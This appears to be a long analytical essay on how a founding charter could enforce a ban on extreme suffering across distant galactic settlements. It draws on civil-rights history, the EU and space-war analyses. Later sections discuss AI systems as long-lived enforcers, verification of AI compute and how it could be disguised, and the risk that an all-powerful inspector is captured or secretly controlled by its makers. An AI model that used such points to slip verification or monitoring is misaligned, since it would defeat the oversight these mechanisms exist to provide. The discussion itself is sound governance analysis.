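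Southern Democrats let the Republican Rutherford Hayes win the disputed presidential election of 1876, on the understanding that he would be more sympathetic to white Southerners. In 1877 he withdrew the soldiers who were protecting the last Republican governments in the South. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights thinks this bargain mostly confirmed a shift in power that had already happened. In Mississippi, for example, Democrats carried 39 of 74 counties in 1873 and 62 in 1875.

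### Decades without enforcement

The amendments remained in force on paper, but Southern states found ways around their wording. Mississippi's 1890 constitution let registrars reject anyone who could not give a "reasonable" interpretation of it, a test that did not mention race. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 5,320 in 1900, after it had adopted a similar constitution.

Individual claims also failed. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a Black man from Alabama asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and thousands of others to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if most white people in the state were determined to keep Black people from voting, a name on a piece of paper would not defeat them. He told Giles to look to the state or to Congress. Giles then sued for damages and lost on technical grounds.

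When courts did intervene, states changed their methods. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down the white primary, which had kept Black voters out of the Democratic Party's choice of candidates in a region where the Democrat nearly always won. South Carolina then repealed all its laws on primaries so that it could claim its primaries were private. After a court rejected that claim, the state's Democrats required voters to swear that they believed in racial segregation, and challenging the oath took another lawsuit.

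Mobs lynched Black people with little risk of punishment. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, recorded 3,446 Black victims between 1882 and 1968. The House passed an anti-lynching bill in 1922, but Southern senators blocked it, and Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt told Black leaders that Southerners held the key places on most committees, and that if he supported an anti-lynching bill they would "block every bill I ask Congress to pass" (quoted in Gibson (2005), *Boundary Control*, a study of authoritarian provinces in democratic countries).

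Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that denied the vote to some of its men was supposed to lose seats in the House in proportion. Congress never applied this penalty, so Southern politicians held extra seats for people they did not allow to vote. The same thing could happen on a larger scale in a union of shares if votes depended on population, because a regime could then gain influence by creating more victims.

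### Little Rock and the power of money

In September 1957, three years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers and took command of the Guard. Soldiers escorted the students to class, but the next year the governor closed the city's high schools to avoid integrating them. Troops couldn't run the schools of eleven Southern states, and in 1964 only about one in a hundred Black children in the South went to school with any white children.

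Money and persistent litigation did far more to desegregate Southern schools. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government cut off funds to segregated schools, and Congress greatly increased those funds the following year. By 1973 about nine in ten Black children in the South had some white schoolmates. Elizabeth Cascio and colleagues (2010) found that districts with more money at stake were more likely to desegregate in the first years, though often only as much as the rules required. Tougher court orders after 1968 probably explain much of the later change.

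By then the federal government had stronger reasons to act than in Roosevelt's time. Millions of Black people had moved to Northern states, where they could vote and where politicians wanted their support. Segregation also embarrassed the United States in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. In March 1965, television viewers watched Alabama police attack people marching for the vote in Selma. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act five months later.

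### What the Voting Rights Act changed

Three earlier laws had let the federal government sue over discrimination against voters, but the cases were slow and reached few counties. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 used an automatic formula instead. It covered any state or county that had a literacy test or a similar requirement in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults were registered or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election. The Act immediately suspended the tests in those places. The attorney general could send federal examiners to list qualified voters, whom local officials then had to put on the roll. Covered places also had to obtain federal approval before changing any voting rule, and the burden of proof was on them.

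The table combines the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' figures with those in the Department of Justice's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*.

| State | Black adults registered before the Act | About two years after | In 1988 | White adults registered in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 74.2% | 80.5% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% | 68.4% | 75.0% |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 63.9% |
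| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| North Carolina | 46.8% | 51.3% | 58.2% | 65.6% |

The 59.8% figure for Black voter registration in Mississippi is partly an estimate. Nobody had recorded the race of 176,099 registered voters, and the commission assumed that three quarters of those who had registered since the Act were Black. Counting only voters known to be Black gives 41.1%, still six times the rate before the Act. In Holmes County, where Black adults outnumbered white adults two to one, the rolls listed 20 Black voters before the Act and 5,844 by the end of 1967.

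Federal examiners listed about 151,000 of the South's new non-white voters, and local registrars added about 416,000 Black voters. Many local officials evidently complied once they could no longer use a test as a pretext for turning applicants away, and the prospect of examiners arriving probably encouraged others to comply.

The vote also brought material benefits. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington (2014) compared states that had used literacy tests with states that had not. After the tests ended, turnout rose more in counties with larger Black populations, and state governments sent those counties more money.

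White politicians soon tried to make the new votes count for less. In 1966 Mississippi passed laws that let or required some counties to elect officials by countywide vote instead of by district, so that a white majority could outvote Black neighbourhoods. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that such changes needed federal approval too. Without that requirement, Black voters would have had to challenge each change in court, as they had before 1965.

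### The Act in 2026

The Supreme Court has since removed much of this protection. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it struck down the formula for deciding which places needed approval, which ended the requirement in practice. In 2021, it made voting rules harder to challenge under Section 2, the Act's nationwide ban on racial discrimination. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it narrowed the same section as it applies to electoral maps.

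The dispute in *Callais* was about whether to judge a rule by its intent or its outcome. In 1982 Congress amended Section 2 to cover practices that result in unequal opportunity, because intent is hard to prove. Six of the nine justices now hold that a map breaks the law only if the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination, since that is all the Fifteenth Amendment forbids. Challengers must also show that party loyalty does not explain why Black and white people vote differently. The majority argued that the South has changed enormously and that the old approach pushed states into sorting voters by race. That objection has some force, but a legislature can now defend a map that weakens Black voters by saying that it wanted to weaken Democrats.

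Six Southern states redrew their maps after the *Callais* ruling. The law professor Travis Crum, quoted in WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026), found that Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of the six, largely because Black turnout was so high. Wang reports in *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* that the number of Black House members will fall from 63 to 60. A lower court had found the new lines of one Alabama district "tainted by intentional race-based discrimination", but the Supreme Court let the state use them, and the Black incumbent still won.

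Russell (2026), in *How a Supreme Court Voting Rights Ruling Echoes the End of Reconstruction*, reports that the historian Gregory Downs sees a possible parallel between the ruling and the 1870s. The loss of federal protection resembles that period more closely than its effects so far do, since literacy tests remain illegal and Black Southerners voted in very large numbers in 2026. In both cases, federal institutions began the retreat while the constitutional text stayed the same.

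### The European Union, Hungary and Poland

The European Union has no army and cannot expel a member. Article 7 of its main treaty lets governments suspend a member's voting rights, but only after every other government agrees that the member is seriously and persistently violating the union's values. A milder finding, that there is a clear risk of a serious breach, needs four fifths of the members. The EU began the milder procedure against Poland in 2017, over political control of the courts, and against Hungary in 2018. Poland and Hungary each promised to veto penalties against the other, so neither lost its vote.

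Unanimity would be hard to reach even without such a pact. If each of the other 26 members independently had a 5% chance of protecting the accused, the chance of unanimity would be 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. With 100 other members, it would be below 1%.

The EU could withhold money from a member without a unanimous vote. CEPS's *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026) puts the amount withheld from Hungary since 2022 at about €18 billion, roughly 9% of its annual GDP. In 2021 the EU's court also fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary body that threatened judges' independence. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, deducted the fines from Poland's EU funds. Poland replaced the body with a similar one in 2022.

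Hungary also made partial reforms, and in December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion. According to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023), this was the day before a summit, and Hungary had linked the summit's decisions on Ukraine to its EU money. At the summit, Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, left the room so the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine.

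The European Parliament sued over the release. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), its adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, concluded that the Commission had not properly considered laws that might undo the reforms and had not explained its decision. She also found insufficient evidence of a deal over Orbán's veto, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. Even if there was no deal, the Commission was trying to discipline a government whose vote the union needed, much as Roosevelt needed the votes of Southern senators.

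Voters eventually removed both governments, Poland's in 2023 and Hungary's in April 2026. The frozen money probably contributed to Orbán's defeat, since his opponent Péter Magyar promised to recover it, but corruption and a weak economy also mattered, and nobody can separate their effects. Wahl (2026) records in *Hungary* that nine days after the election, the EU's court found for the first time that a member had broken the union's basic values. The case concerned a 2021 law that restricted what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender people. The judgment came too late to restrain Orbán's government, but it may deter others.

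Zsiros (2026) reports that Magyar agreed with the Commission in May to unblock €16.4 billion. Wahl notes that the money depends on reforms, and that the Article 7 procedure was still open in June. Hungary told the Commission in September that it had met the conditions for a further step, which could release €4.2 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). Wahl also cites two law professors who warn that the Commission released Poland's money too quickly after the 2023 election. They want it to pay Hungary only once new laws are in force and officials are applying them.

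### The European human rights court and Russia

Anyone can bring a claim against a member of the Council of Europe before the European Court of Human Rights, usually after going through the national courts. A committee of governments checks whether the state carries out the judgment. States usually pay the compensation, but they are much less reliable about changing their laws or punishing officials. After the court issued over 200 judgments about killings and disappearances in Chechnya, Russia paid many of the families but punished hardly anyone. A regime with a galaxy's resources could easily pay such compensation and keep torturing people.

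The Council of Europe has rarely removed a member. Greece's military government withdrew the country in 1969, as other members were about to suspend it for abuses that included torture. Greece returned after the regime fell in 1974. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but had not expelled it over Chechnya.

Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September 2022. The European Court of Human Rights can still rule on what Russia did before that date, but not on later abuses. When the opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024, his family could not bring a case to the court over his death. The practical loss may be modest, since Russia had already ignored the court's 2021 order to release him. Even so, people in Russia lost an independent court that would hear their evidence and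 state publicly what had happened to them.

Expulsion makes sense for a trading club, which can withhold its benefits from members who break its rules, but much less sense for enforcing a rule that protects a member's own subjects. A charter should let the union suspend a cruel regime's votes and payments while keeping in force the regime's duties and its victims' right to complain.

### Sharia codes in northern Nigeria

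Twelve of Nigeria's 36 states have adopted criminal codes based on Islamic law since 2000. The codes apply to Muslims and allow amputation for theft and stoning for adultery. Nigeria's constitution overrides state law and forbids torture and inhuman treatment. In 2002 the federal justice minister warned the states that they could not punish Muslims more harshly than other citizens for the same crime. The governors ignored him, and President Olusegun Obasanjo never took them to court. He needed northern support, and he had reason to fear bloodshed after riots over sharia killed around 2,000 people in the city of Kaduna in 2000.

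Defence lawyers achieved more than the president did. Islamic courts sentenced Safiya Hussaini and Amina Lawal to be stoned for adultery, but Nigerian women's groups helped them appeal, and Islamic appeal courts acquitted them in 2002 and 2003. No state is confirmed to have stoned anyone under these codes, although courts have had people flogged and, in a few cases, had hands amputated. The acquittals did not settle whether the codes are constitutional. In 2020 a court in Kano sentenced a singer, Yahaya Sharif-Aminu, to death for blasphemy. A higher court ordered a retrial, and in 2025 the Supreme Court allowed him to appeal.

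### How local rulers keep the centre out

Gibson explains cases like these by arguing that local rulers are safest when a conflict stays local. They dominate the courts, councils and parties of their own province. They also gain influence in national politics, where they can offer votes, and try to control the links between the two levels, such as federal money. Their opponents do best when they can bring in national allies. In *Subnational Authoritarianism in the United States* (2013), Gibson applies the same idea to the American South.

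Such rulers can grow stronger when the national government becomes democratic. José Murat was governor of the Mexican state of Oaxaca when his party lost the presidency in 2000, after seventy years in power. The new president needed the cooperation of opposition governors, and Murat's rivals within his own party no longer ran the national government, so his control of the state grew. In five years he suspended or removed the authorities of 140 of Oaxaca's 570 municipalities, including 48 run by the state's opposition.

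Argentina shows how much enforcement depends on the central government's interests. Carlos Juárez and his allies had dominated the province of Santiago del Estero since 1949. After a riot in 1993, President Carlos Menem took over the provincial government but left Juárez's political machine alone because it delivered votes for Menem. Juárez won the governorship again in 1995.

In 2003 the murders of two young women led to large silent marches. The local bishop supported the marchers and reached the national justice minister through the Catholic Church. In 2004 President Néstor Kirchner, who distrusted Juárez for his ties to rival politicians, used the same federal power to remove Juárez's wife as governor and have the couple arrested. His officials then held a clean election, which his candidate lost. Menem and Kirchner had the same legal authority and both acted partly for selfish reasons,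 but Menem gained from keeping the machine and Kirchner from breaking it up.

National and foreign attention can also backfire, so allies are most useful when local people can tell them what would help. In 2003 the Nigerian women's group BAOBAB asked people abroad to stop sending mass protest letters about Amina Lawal. It pointed out that the governor of Zamfara state had boasted of defying such letters, and that officials there had flogged a teenager, Bariya Magazu, before her appeal was over.

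### Which tools worked

| Tool | Best result | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme law | Gave the other tools a legal basis | Southern states evaded it for most of a century |
| Individual claims | Ended the white primary | Russia paid for killings in Chechnya but hardly punished anyone |
| Central officials | Opened the voter rolls after 1965 | Could not protect voters once the troops stood down in the 1870s |
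| Money | Helped to desegregate Southern schools | Hungary made partial reforms and was paid for them |
| Troops | Got nine students into school in Little Rock | The governor closed the schools a year later |
| Suspension or expulsion | Put pressure on the Greek dictatorship | Poland and Hungary blocked the first; Russia's victims lost a court through the second |

The Voting Rights Act is the clearest success, mainly because it did not rely on the officials who had been breaking the law. A formula determined which states were covered, so nobody had to persuade reluctant politicians to accuse a particular state. Federal examiners could register voters themselves, and covered states had to justify new voting rules before using them. A charter could copy all of this, for example by sending inspectors automatically whenever energy use in a share crossed a set level.

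People inside the offending state also took part in nearly every success. Marchers in Selma and Santiago del Estero made the abuse hard to ignore, and new Black voters gave Southern politicians a reason to behave differently after the examiners left. Outside money and officials worked best when they gave such people a chance to act. That is discouraging for minds that a regime creates to be victims, but it suggests that a charter should protect dissenters among the regime's ordinary subjects, who may be the only ones able to report the abuse.

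The centre also had something the member needed or force it could not resist. Arkansas could not hold off federal paratroopers, and Hungary wanted payments that the EU made over several years. A group that already had full possession of well-defended galaxies would be in a much stronger position than either.

### When the centre is indifferent or abusive

For most of the period between 1877 and 1957, the US federal government was indifferent to rights violations by the states, and no legal tool made up for this. Victims could sue, but judges hesitated to issue orders that no president would enforce. A charter could fund inspectors in advance and let an independent prosecutor start cases, but it could not make a majority care about violations.

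A centre that actively supports cruelty is worse, because it can use the same powers to enforce that cruelty. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal commissioners sent people who had escaped from slavery back to their owners. A commissioner earned ten dollars for each person he sent back and five for each one he released, and the accused could not testify. Several Northern states tried to protect these people by guaranteeing them jury trials or refusing the use of state jails. When Wisconsin's highest court freed a man who had helped someone escape, the US Supreme Court unanimously overruled it in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), so the supremacy of federal law protected slaveholders.

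The charter should therefore give the central authority the power to stop extreme suffering, but not to order a member to cause or assist in it. Victims should be able to bring claims against the authority as well as their own rulers. These limits would help only while somebody could enforce them. *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* concludes that federalism offers almost no protection when the national government itself turns authoritarian, because the two levels of government are too entangled for either to insulate itself from the other. Shares millions of light years apart would be far less entangled, which would make them safer from an abusive central authority but also make it harder for a decent one to reach the people inside them.

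## Technical limits on monitoring and enforcement across space

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide and nothing travels faster than light, so news of a torture chamber on the far side would take about 100,000 years to arrive, and any response would take at least as long again. A charter for distant shares of the galaxy therefore can't depend on a central government to receive complaints and send help.

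### The cost of delay

If an enforcer is d light years away and its ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the number of years between a crime and the arrival of help is

d(1 + 1/v)

A call for help from 100,000 light years away would take 100,000 years to arrive, and a response travelling at half the speed of light would take another 200,000. The total delay of 300,000 years is roughly how long our species has existed. Even if the response travelled at light speed, the victims would have suffered for 200,000 years. A billionth of the Sun's output could power 19 quadrillion minds, and if they all suffered for that long, the total would be about 400 million times as much suffering as if every human ever born had suffered throughout an 80-year life.

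Delay also weakens deterrence. A mortal ruler has little to fear from a penalty that arrives 200,000 years later, and an immortal one would have all that time to prepare. Rescuers would be acting on outdated information and might find that the regime had reformed long ago or had moved its victims.

The same formula gives much shorter delays at short range. A neighbour ten light years away, travelling at half the speed of light, could arrive within 30 years. That is a terrible wait for a victim, but the neighbour can at least intervene, which a distant capital can't.

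### Regions that pass out of reach

The expansion of space sets a harder limit on enforcement between galaxies. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with Andromeda and some smaller galaxies in the Local Group, but more distant galaxies are moving away from us ever faster. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years applies to a one-way trip. Enforcement from home takes three trips: settlers go out, news comes back and a response goes out. Each trip uses up part of that distance, so enforcement can't reach as far as settlement.

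| What has to happen, at the speed of light | Furthest distance (light years) | Galaxies within it |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers arrive | 16.5 billion | 20 billion |
| Settlers arrive and news returns | 8.25 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Settlers arrive, news returns and a response arrives | 5.5 billion | 740 million |

An enforcer based on Earth could respond to abuse in less than 4% of the galaxies that settlers could reach, even if the settlers left today and the abuse began when they landed. Slower ships would reduce this share further.

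The area within reach also shrinks with time. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum post about dangers to galactic civilisations, expects the Local Group to be cut off from the rest of the universe in 100–150 billion years. Light that left a lost region before the cut-off would keep arriving, so people at home might watch an atrocity they could no longer stop. No rescue, court order or improved version of the charter could reach the region, so only people already there could correct anything.

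### Why many expect defence to win

Even if a territory is within reach, rescuers might be unable to fight their way in. Wiblin's *War in space* describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of an imagined war between two neighbouring galaxies, each using the energy of all its stars. The attacker has lasers, very fast missiles and invasion ships.

The lasers give no warning and might deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam can hit a star or a planet on a predictable orbit, but it will almost certainly miss a habitat that keeps changing course.

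Missiles can steer as they approach, but they travel more slowly than the light from their launch. If a missile is launched from d light-years away and travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, the defender has at most d(1/v − 1) years of warning.

| Distance | Missile at 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 10 years | 1.1 years | 5 weeks |
| 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
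| 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Defenders only have to push a missile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did.

Invasion ships are the weakest of the three because they have to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that they must carry their own braking fuel, which also has to be accelerated. If a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, the ship must set out with a mass of 243 tonnes for every tonne it delivers in order to stop from half the speed of light. To stop from 90% of the speed of light, it needs about 2.5 million tonnes. Braking against interstellar gas might save some of that fuel, but the ship would still be visible for a very long time as it slowed down.

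Rescue is especially difficult because lasers and missiles can only destroy. To free prisoners, rescuers have to slow down and take control of the computers the prisoners run on. Destroying those computers from a distance would end the suffering by killing the victims, and it would work only if the regime kept the computers somewhere predictable.

### The case against defence dominance

Millidge assumes a defender that is mature, spread out and paranoid. Wiblin points out that a young civilisation crowded around a few planets would be extremely vulnerable, and new settlers would be in that position for some time. Collectors in orderly orbits around a star use its energy more efficiently than scattered habitats do, but they are easier to hit, so a regime that wants as much computing as possible must accept some danger. Judging by the table, a share made up of a few neighbouring stars is also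 much less secure than a whole galaxy, because five weeks is not long to prepare for a missile.

*Colder War*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that deterrence fails in space because solar systems would notice incoming ships too late, which makes pre-emptive strikes nearly certain. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* adds that destruction has always been easier than defence, and gives the example of nuclear weapons, which could destroy in an hour a country that took centuries to build. Its most extreme example is vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing behind, though nobody knows whether it is possible. Military analysts debate whether attackers also have the advantage near Earth. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that they currently do, but this has little bearing on conflict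 across galaxies.

Defence probably has the advantage over intergalactic distances, unless something like vacuum decay is possible. Between neighbouring stars, it is still unclear whether attack or defence has the advantage, because that depends on how early a defender notices an attack.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that if defence does beat attack, the first division of space could last almost indefinitely, and later trades or gifts would still depend heavily on who started with what. Wiblin grants that a fanatic who valued destruction for its own sake might attack anyway, though everyone would see the war and others might join in against the fanatic.

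### Deudney and Torres on distant settlements

The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects space settlement to lead to conflict rather than peaceful coexistence. His book *Dark Skies* (2020) treats settlement as a threat comparable to nuclear war. He worries, among other things, that any technology able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he wants humanity to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries. Bowen's review of the book quotes Deudney's complaint that visions of life in space "discount the potential for violence and totalitarianism".

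The philosopher Émile Torres argues that space settlers would evolve into different species with different minds, too far apart for any common government to keep the peace, and that each would have a reason to strike first. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that, for settlement, "the longer the delay, the better". The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that this picture is largely flawed, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

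Deudney's argument is strongest inside the solar system, where distances are short and Earth can't move out of the way. Torres's argument depends on first strikes succeeding, which Millidge's analysis makes doubtful between galaxies. But Torres is right that distance rules out an ordinary common government, and that matters for a minimum rule even if nobody goes to war.

### Why enforcement has to leave with the settlers

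Since help would come too late or not at all, whatever enforces the rule must travel with the settlers or be in place before they arrive. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* reaches the same conclusion about other dangers and calls for governance to be ready before the first mission leaves. One commenter thought this would need no special effort, because humanity will surely build a superintelligence before it has an interstellar civilisation. The post's author replied that the first mission might still leave before the superintelligence is built and start an expansion that nobody controls.

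Faster ships could overtake an early mission. If the early mission travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and had a century's head start, a ship at half the speed of light would catch it in 25 years. But the settlers might reject the rule the faster ship brought, which they would have had no chance to negotiate.

In *JordanStone's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, JordanStone asks whether any system could stop everyone in a galaxy from creating digital minds that suffer, and says he has no idea. He suspects expansion may become unstoppable once Mars has a self-sustaining colony.

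### Resident monitors

The simplest option is to send inspectors to live in each share. They could investigate immediately, and could learn the local language and customs well enough to notice when something was wrong. But they would depend on the people they were watching, and over thousands of years a regime could bribe them, kill them or raise their successors.

If monitors had to send a signed message every year to the holders of neighbouring shares, those neighbours would notice if a regime killed the monitors, because the messages would stop. The regime might instead force the monitors to keep signing, so they would need a way to include a hidden warning. The neighbours would also have to be close enough to act, and willing to.

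### Automated enforcers

AI systems could monitor and enforce the rules without ageing or needing a salary. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work people can do, would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The goals of human institutions change because members die and their successors interpret the founding documents differently. An institution using AI could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and repair any that changed. It could also preserve AI systems that understood the founders' intentions and consult them about unforeseen cases.

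Copying is very effective against random errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03%. With eleven copies, the chance that a majority are corrupted is about one in two billion.

Automated enforcement cannot correct a mistake that all the copies share. If the designers wrote a rule that overlooked some kind of mind, the enforcers would keep overlooking it for a trillion years. Finnveden and his co-authors also assume that people will learn how to build AI systems that reliably have the goals their makers intended, which nobody can yet verify. Holden Karnofsky's own argument relies on the idea of very stable societies, and he calls that idea one of its weakest points in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. Still, automated enforcement is the only option here that could plausibly outlast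 the journey by millions of years.

### Limits built into equipment

Designers could instead build the rule into the settlers' computers, which would run only minds with permits. This might work for a small colony that can't make its own chips. But a colony that has to survive alone must be able to make everything, including chips, and one workshop producing unrestricted computers would defeat the scheme. The limits would last only if they also covered every factory, and the factories' control system would then be an automated enforcer.

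No group would accept a galaxy under an energy cap low enough to prevent large-scale suffering. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* suggests limiting each civilisation to less energy than it would need to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. That makes sense for a disaster that takes a star's whole output, but suffering takes far less. To keep a regime from running more than a billion minds at 20 watts each, the cap would have to be 20 gigawatts, well under 1% of the power humanity uses now.

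### Shares released in stages

A group might first receive one star system, then a hundred, then a galaxy, with an inspection before each step. Ten stages of 10,000 years each would lose about 300,000 galaxies to cosmic expansion, only 0.0015% of those within reach. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* also considers delaying large-scale settlement to keep options open.

Releasing resources in stages should work well on groups that are impatient or only mildly cruel, since they have something to lose at every stage. A patient fanatic would follow the rules until the last stage and then do as he liked. The charter could require that the final part never be released, but a custodian would have to hold it and would need enough force to keep everyone else out.

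The best time to ask for these safeguards is before departure, when groups still want something from each other. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects space settlement to increase suffering but recommends that people who share his concern let others pursue settlement in exchange for stronger safety measures.

### What verification of computing can detect now

Researchers have started to work on a small version of the monitoring problem, which is how governments that agreed to limit AI could check that their rivals complied. Outsiders can find large data centres from satellite photographs, building work and electricity use. Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and patterns of power use and network traffic can help them distinguish training a large model from other work. A customer could make this much harder by disguising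 the work.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more thorough method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips and re-run parts of the recorded training to see whether the fingerprints matched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could back each other up, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It cautions that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

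Light delay is useful for checking a chip's location. If a chip answers a message within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, so inspectors can confirm that it has not moved to another continent.

Some of these methods would scale well. If a regime hid its victims on a billionth of its registered computers, inspectors who checked three billion at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those computers. Automated inspectors could check that many. Unregistered computers are the harder problem. All computing gives off heat, but heat equal to a billionth of the Sun's output would not show up in measurements of the total, which varies by about a million times that amount over the Sun's eleven-year cycle. An inspector in the same system could look for the source directly, but one in another galaxy would have no chance of finding it.

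### Computation and suffering

Inspectors cannot tell whether anyone on a computer is suffering just by finding the computer. Simulations of the weather and of a prisoner can use the same chips and the same amount of power, and encryption can hide which one is running. Full access to the program would help, but inspectors would still need to know which programs can feel, and there is no accepted test for this.

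A charter might require a permit for any program with certain features, such as a model of its own body or a detailed copy of a human brain. This would partly avoid the problem of judging which programs can suffer, because inspectors would only have to find programs that have these features but no permit. The rule would cover some harmless software and miss some unfamiliar minds.

Shavit's method would also need changing. Re-running part of a record is harmless when it describes the training of a program that cannot feel, but if the record describes a tormented mind, the inspector would make that mind suffer again.

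### An inspector that nobody can resist

An inspector who can see into every computer and overpower the owner of any share could be worse than the regimes it watches. A fanatical group that captured the inspector would control all its neighbours without having to conquer them. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* acknowledges that a galactic enforcer might become corrupt or drift from its original values, and that such a body is hard to reconcile with freedom.

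Suppose that cruel actors would hold 1% of all resources without inspection, and that an all-powerful inspector would stop them all. Suppose also that anyone who captured the inspector would control all resources and use them just as cruelly. The inspector reduces expected suffering only if the chance of capture is below 1%. For that chance to stay below 1% over a million years, the yearly chance must be less than about one in a hundred million. No human government has come anywhere near that. Error-corrected machines might, but only if their makers gave them the right goals and did not give themselves secret control.

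Weaker inspectors do less damage when they fail.

| Design | Powers | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single enforcer | Sees everything and can overpower any share | Its captor rules every share |
| Mutual policing | Shares watch and restrain each other | Neighbours look away, or several cruel shares join forces |
| Alarm only | Looks for listed signs, deletes everything else and can only alert others | It stays silent or raises false alarms |
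| Alarm with divided keys | As above, but a set number of neighbours can together open the evidence and pause computers | A few captured neighbours can block a rescue |

*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* discusses the first three. According to the paper, mutual policing would probably break down often if there are billions of civilisations, because a few of them can always ignore the limit. Jacob Watts, whom the paper credits with the alarm, suggested building it into everyone's infrastructure and having it immediately delete irrelevant data. That protects privacy very well, but an accused government would want evidence it could challenge, so the alarm should keep a sealed copy of whatever set it off.

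Dividing the keys makes capture much harder. Suppose that ten neighbours hold keys, any seven can act together, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling under fanatical control. Fanatics would then have about a one in 110,000 chance of holding at least seven keys, and about a 1.3% chance of holding at least four, which is enough to block a rescue. Requiring fewer keys would make rescue more reliable but abuse more likely. The neighbours' risks would also not be independent, since an ideology that won over one of them could spread to the others.

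The keys should only allow the neighbours to pause a computer and preserve its contents. In a society of digital minds, deleting those contents would kill the inhabitants, whereas a pause stops the suffering at once and the neighbours can undo it if the alarm was false. Someone who held enough keys could still do great harm by freezing an entire population, but a frozen population does not suffer, so misuse of this power would be much less dangerous than misuse of the single enforcer's.

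## Constitutional evidence on fixing a rule at the founding

Groups would have to agree on inspectors, alarms and divided keys before any settlers left, so a minimum rule would have to be part of the founding charter. It would have to last for as long as anyone could break it. National constitutions are the closest evidence on whether this is possible. Most have lasted less than a human lifetime, and drafters who tried to make a clause unamendable sometimes chose the wrong clause.

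### Why the founding may be the best moment

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree more easily on general rules than on particular decisions, because they don't know which side of future disputes they will be on. For example, a religious group might see a 10% chance that it will one day be able to torment its enemies and a 5% chance that its enemies will torment its members. If being tormented is 20 times as bad for the group as tormenting others is good, the group's expected benefit from a ban is ten times its expected loss.

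This reasoning protects only those whom the founders might turn out to be. The founders know they will never be minds that a rival creates from scratch, and no one represents such minds at the founding. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent most beings who matter morally, since these are future people, animals and digital minds. The founders' self-interest may still help newly created minds indirectly. An inspector could hardly tell a stolen copy of a founder's mind from a newly created one, so founders who want to protect their copies have a reason to protect both.

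A group also loses more by refusing before it has received its share. Rhode Island refused to ratify the US Constitution until May 1790, when the Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade with the other states. Its convention then ratified by 34 votes to 32. The European Union likewise requires candidates to show that their institutions protect human rights before they join. Hungary met that requirement in 2004, and the EU had much less leverage over it afterwards.

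### The first group to control superintelligence

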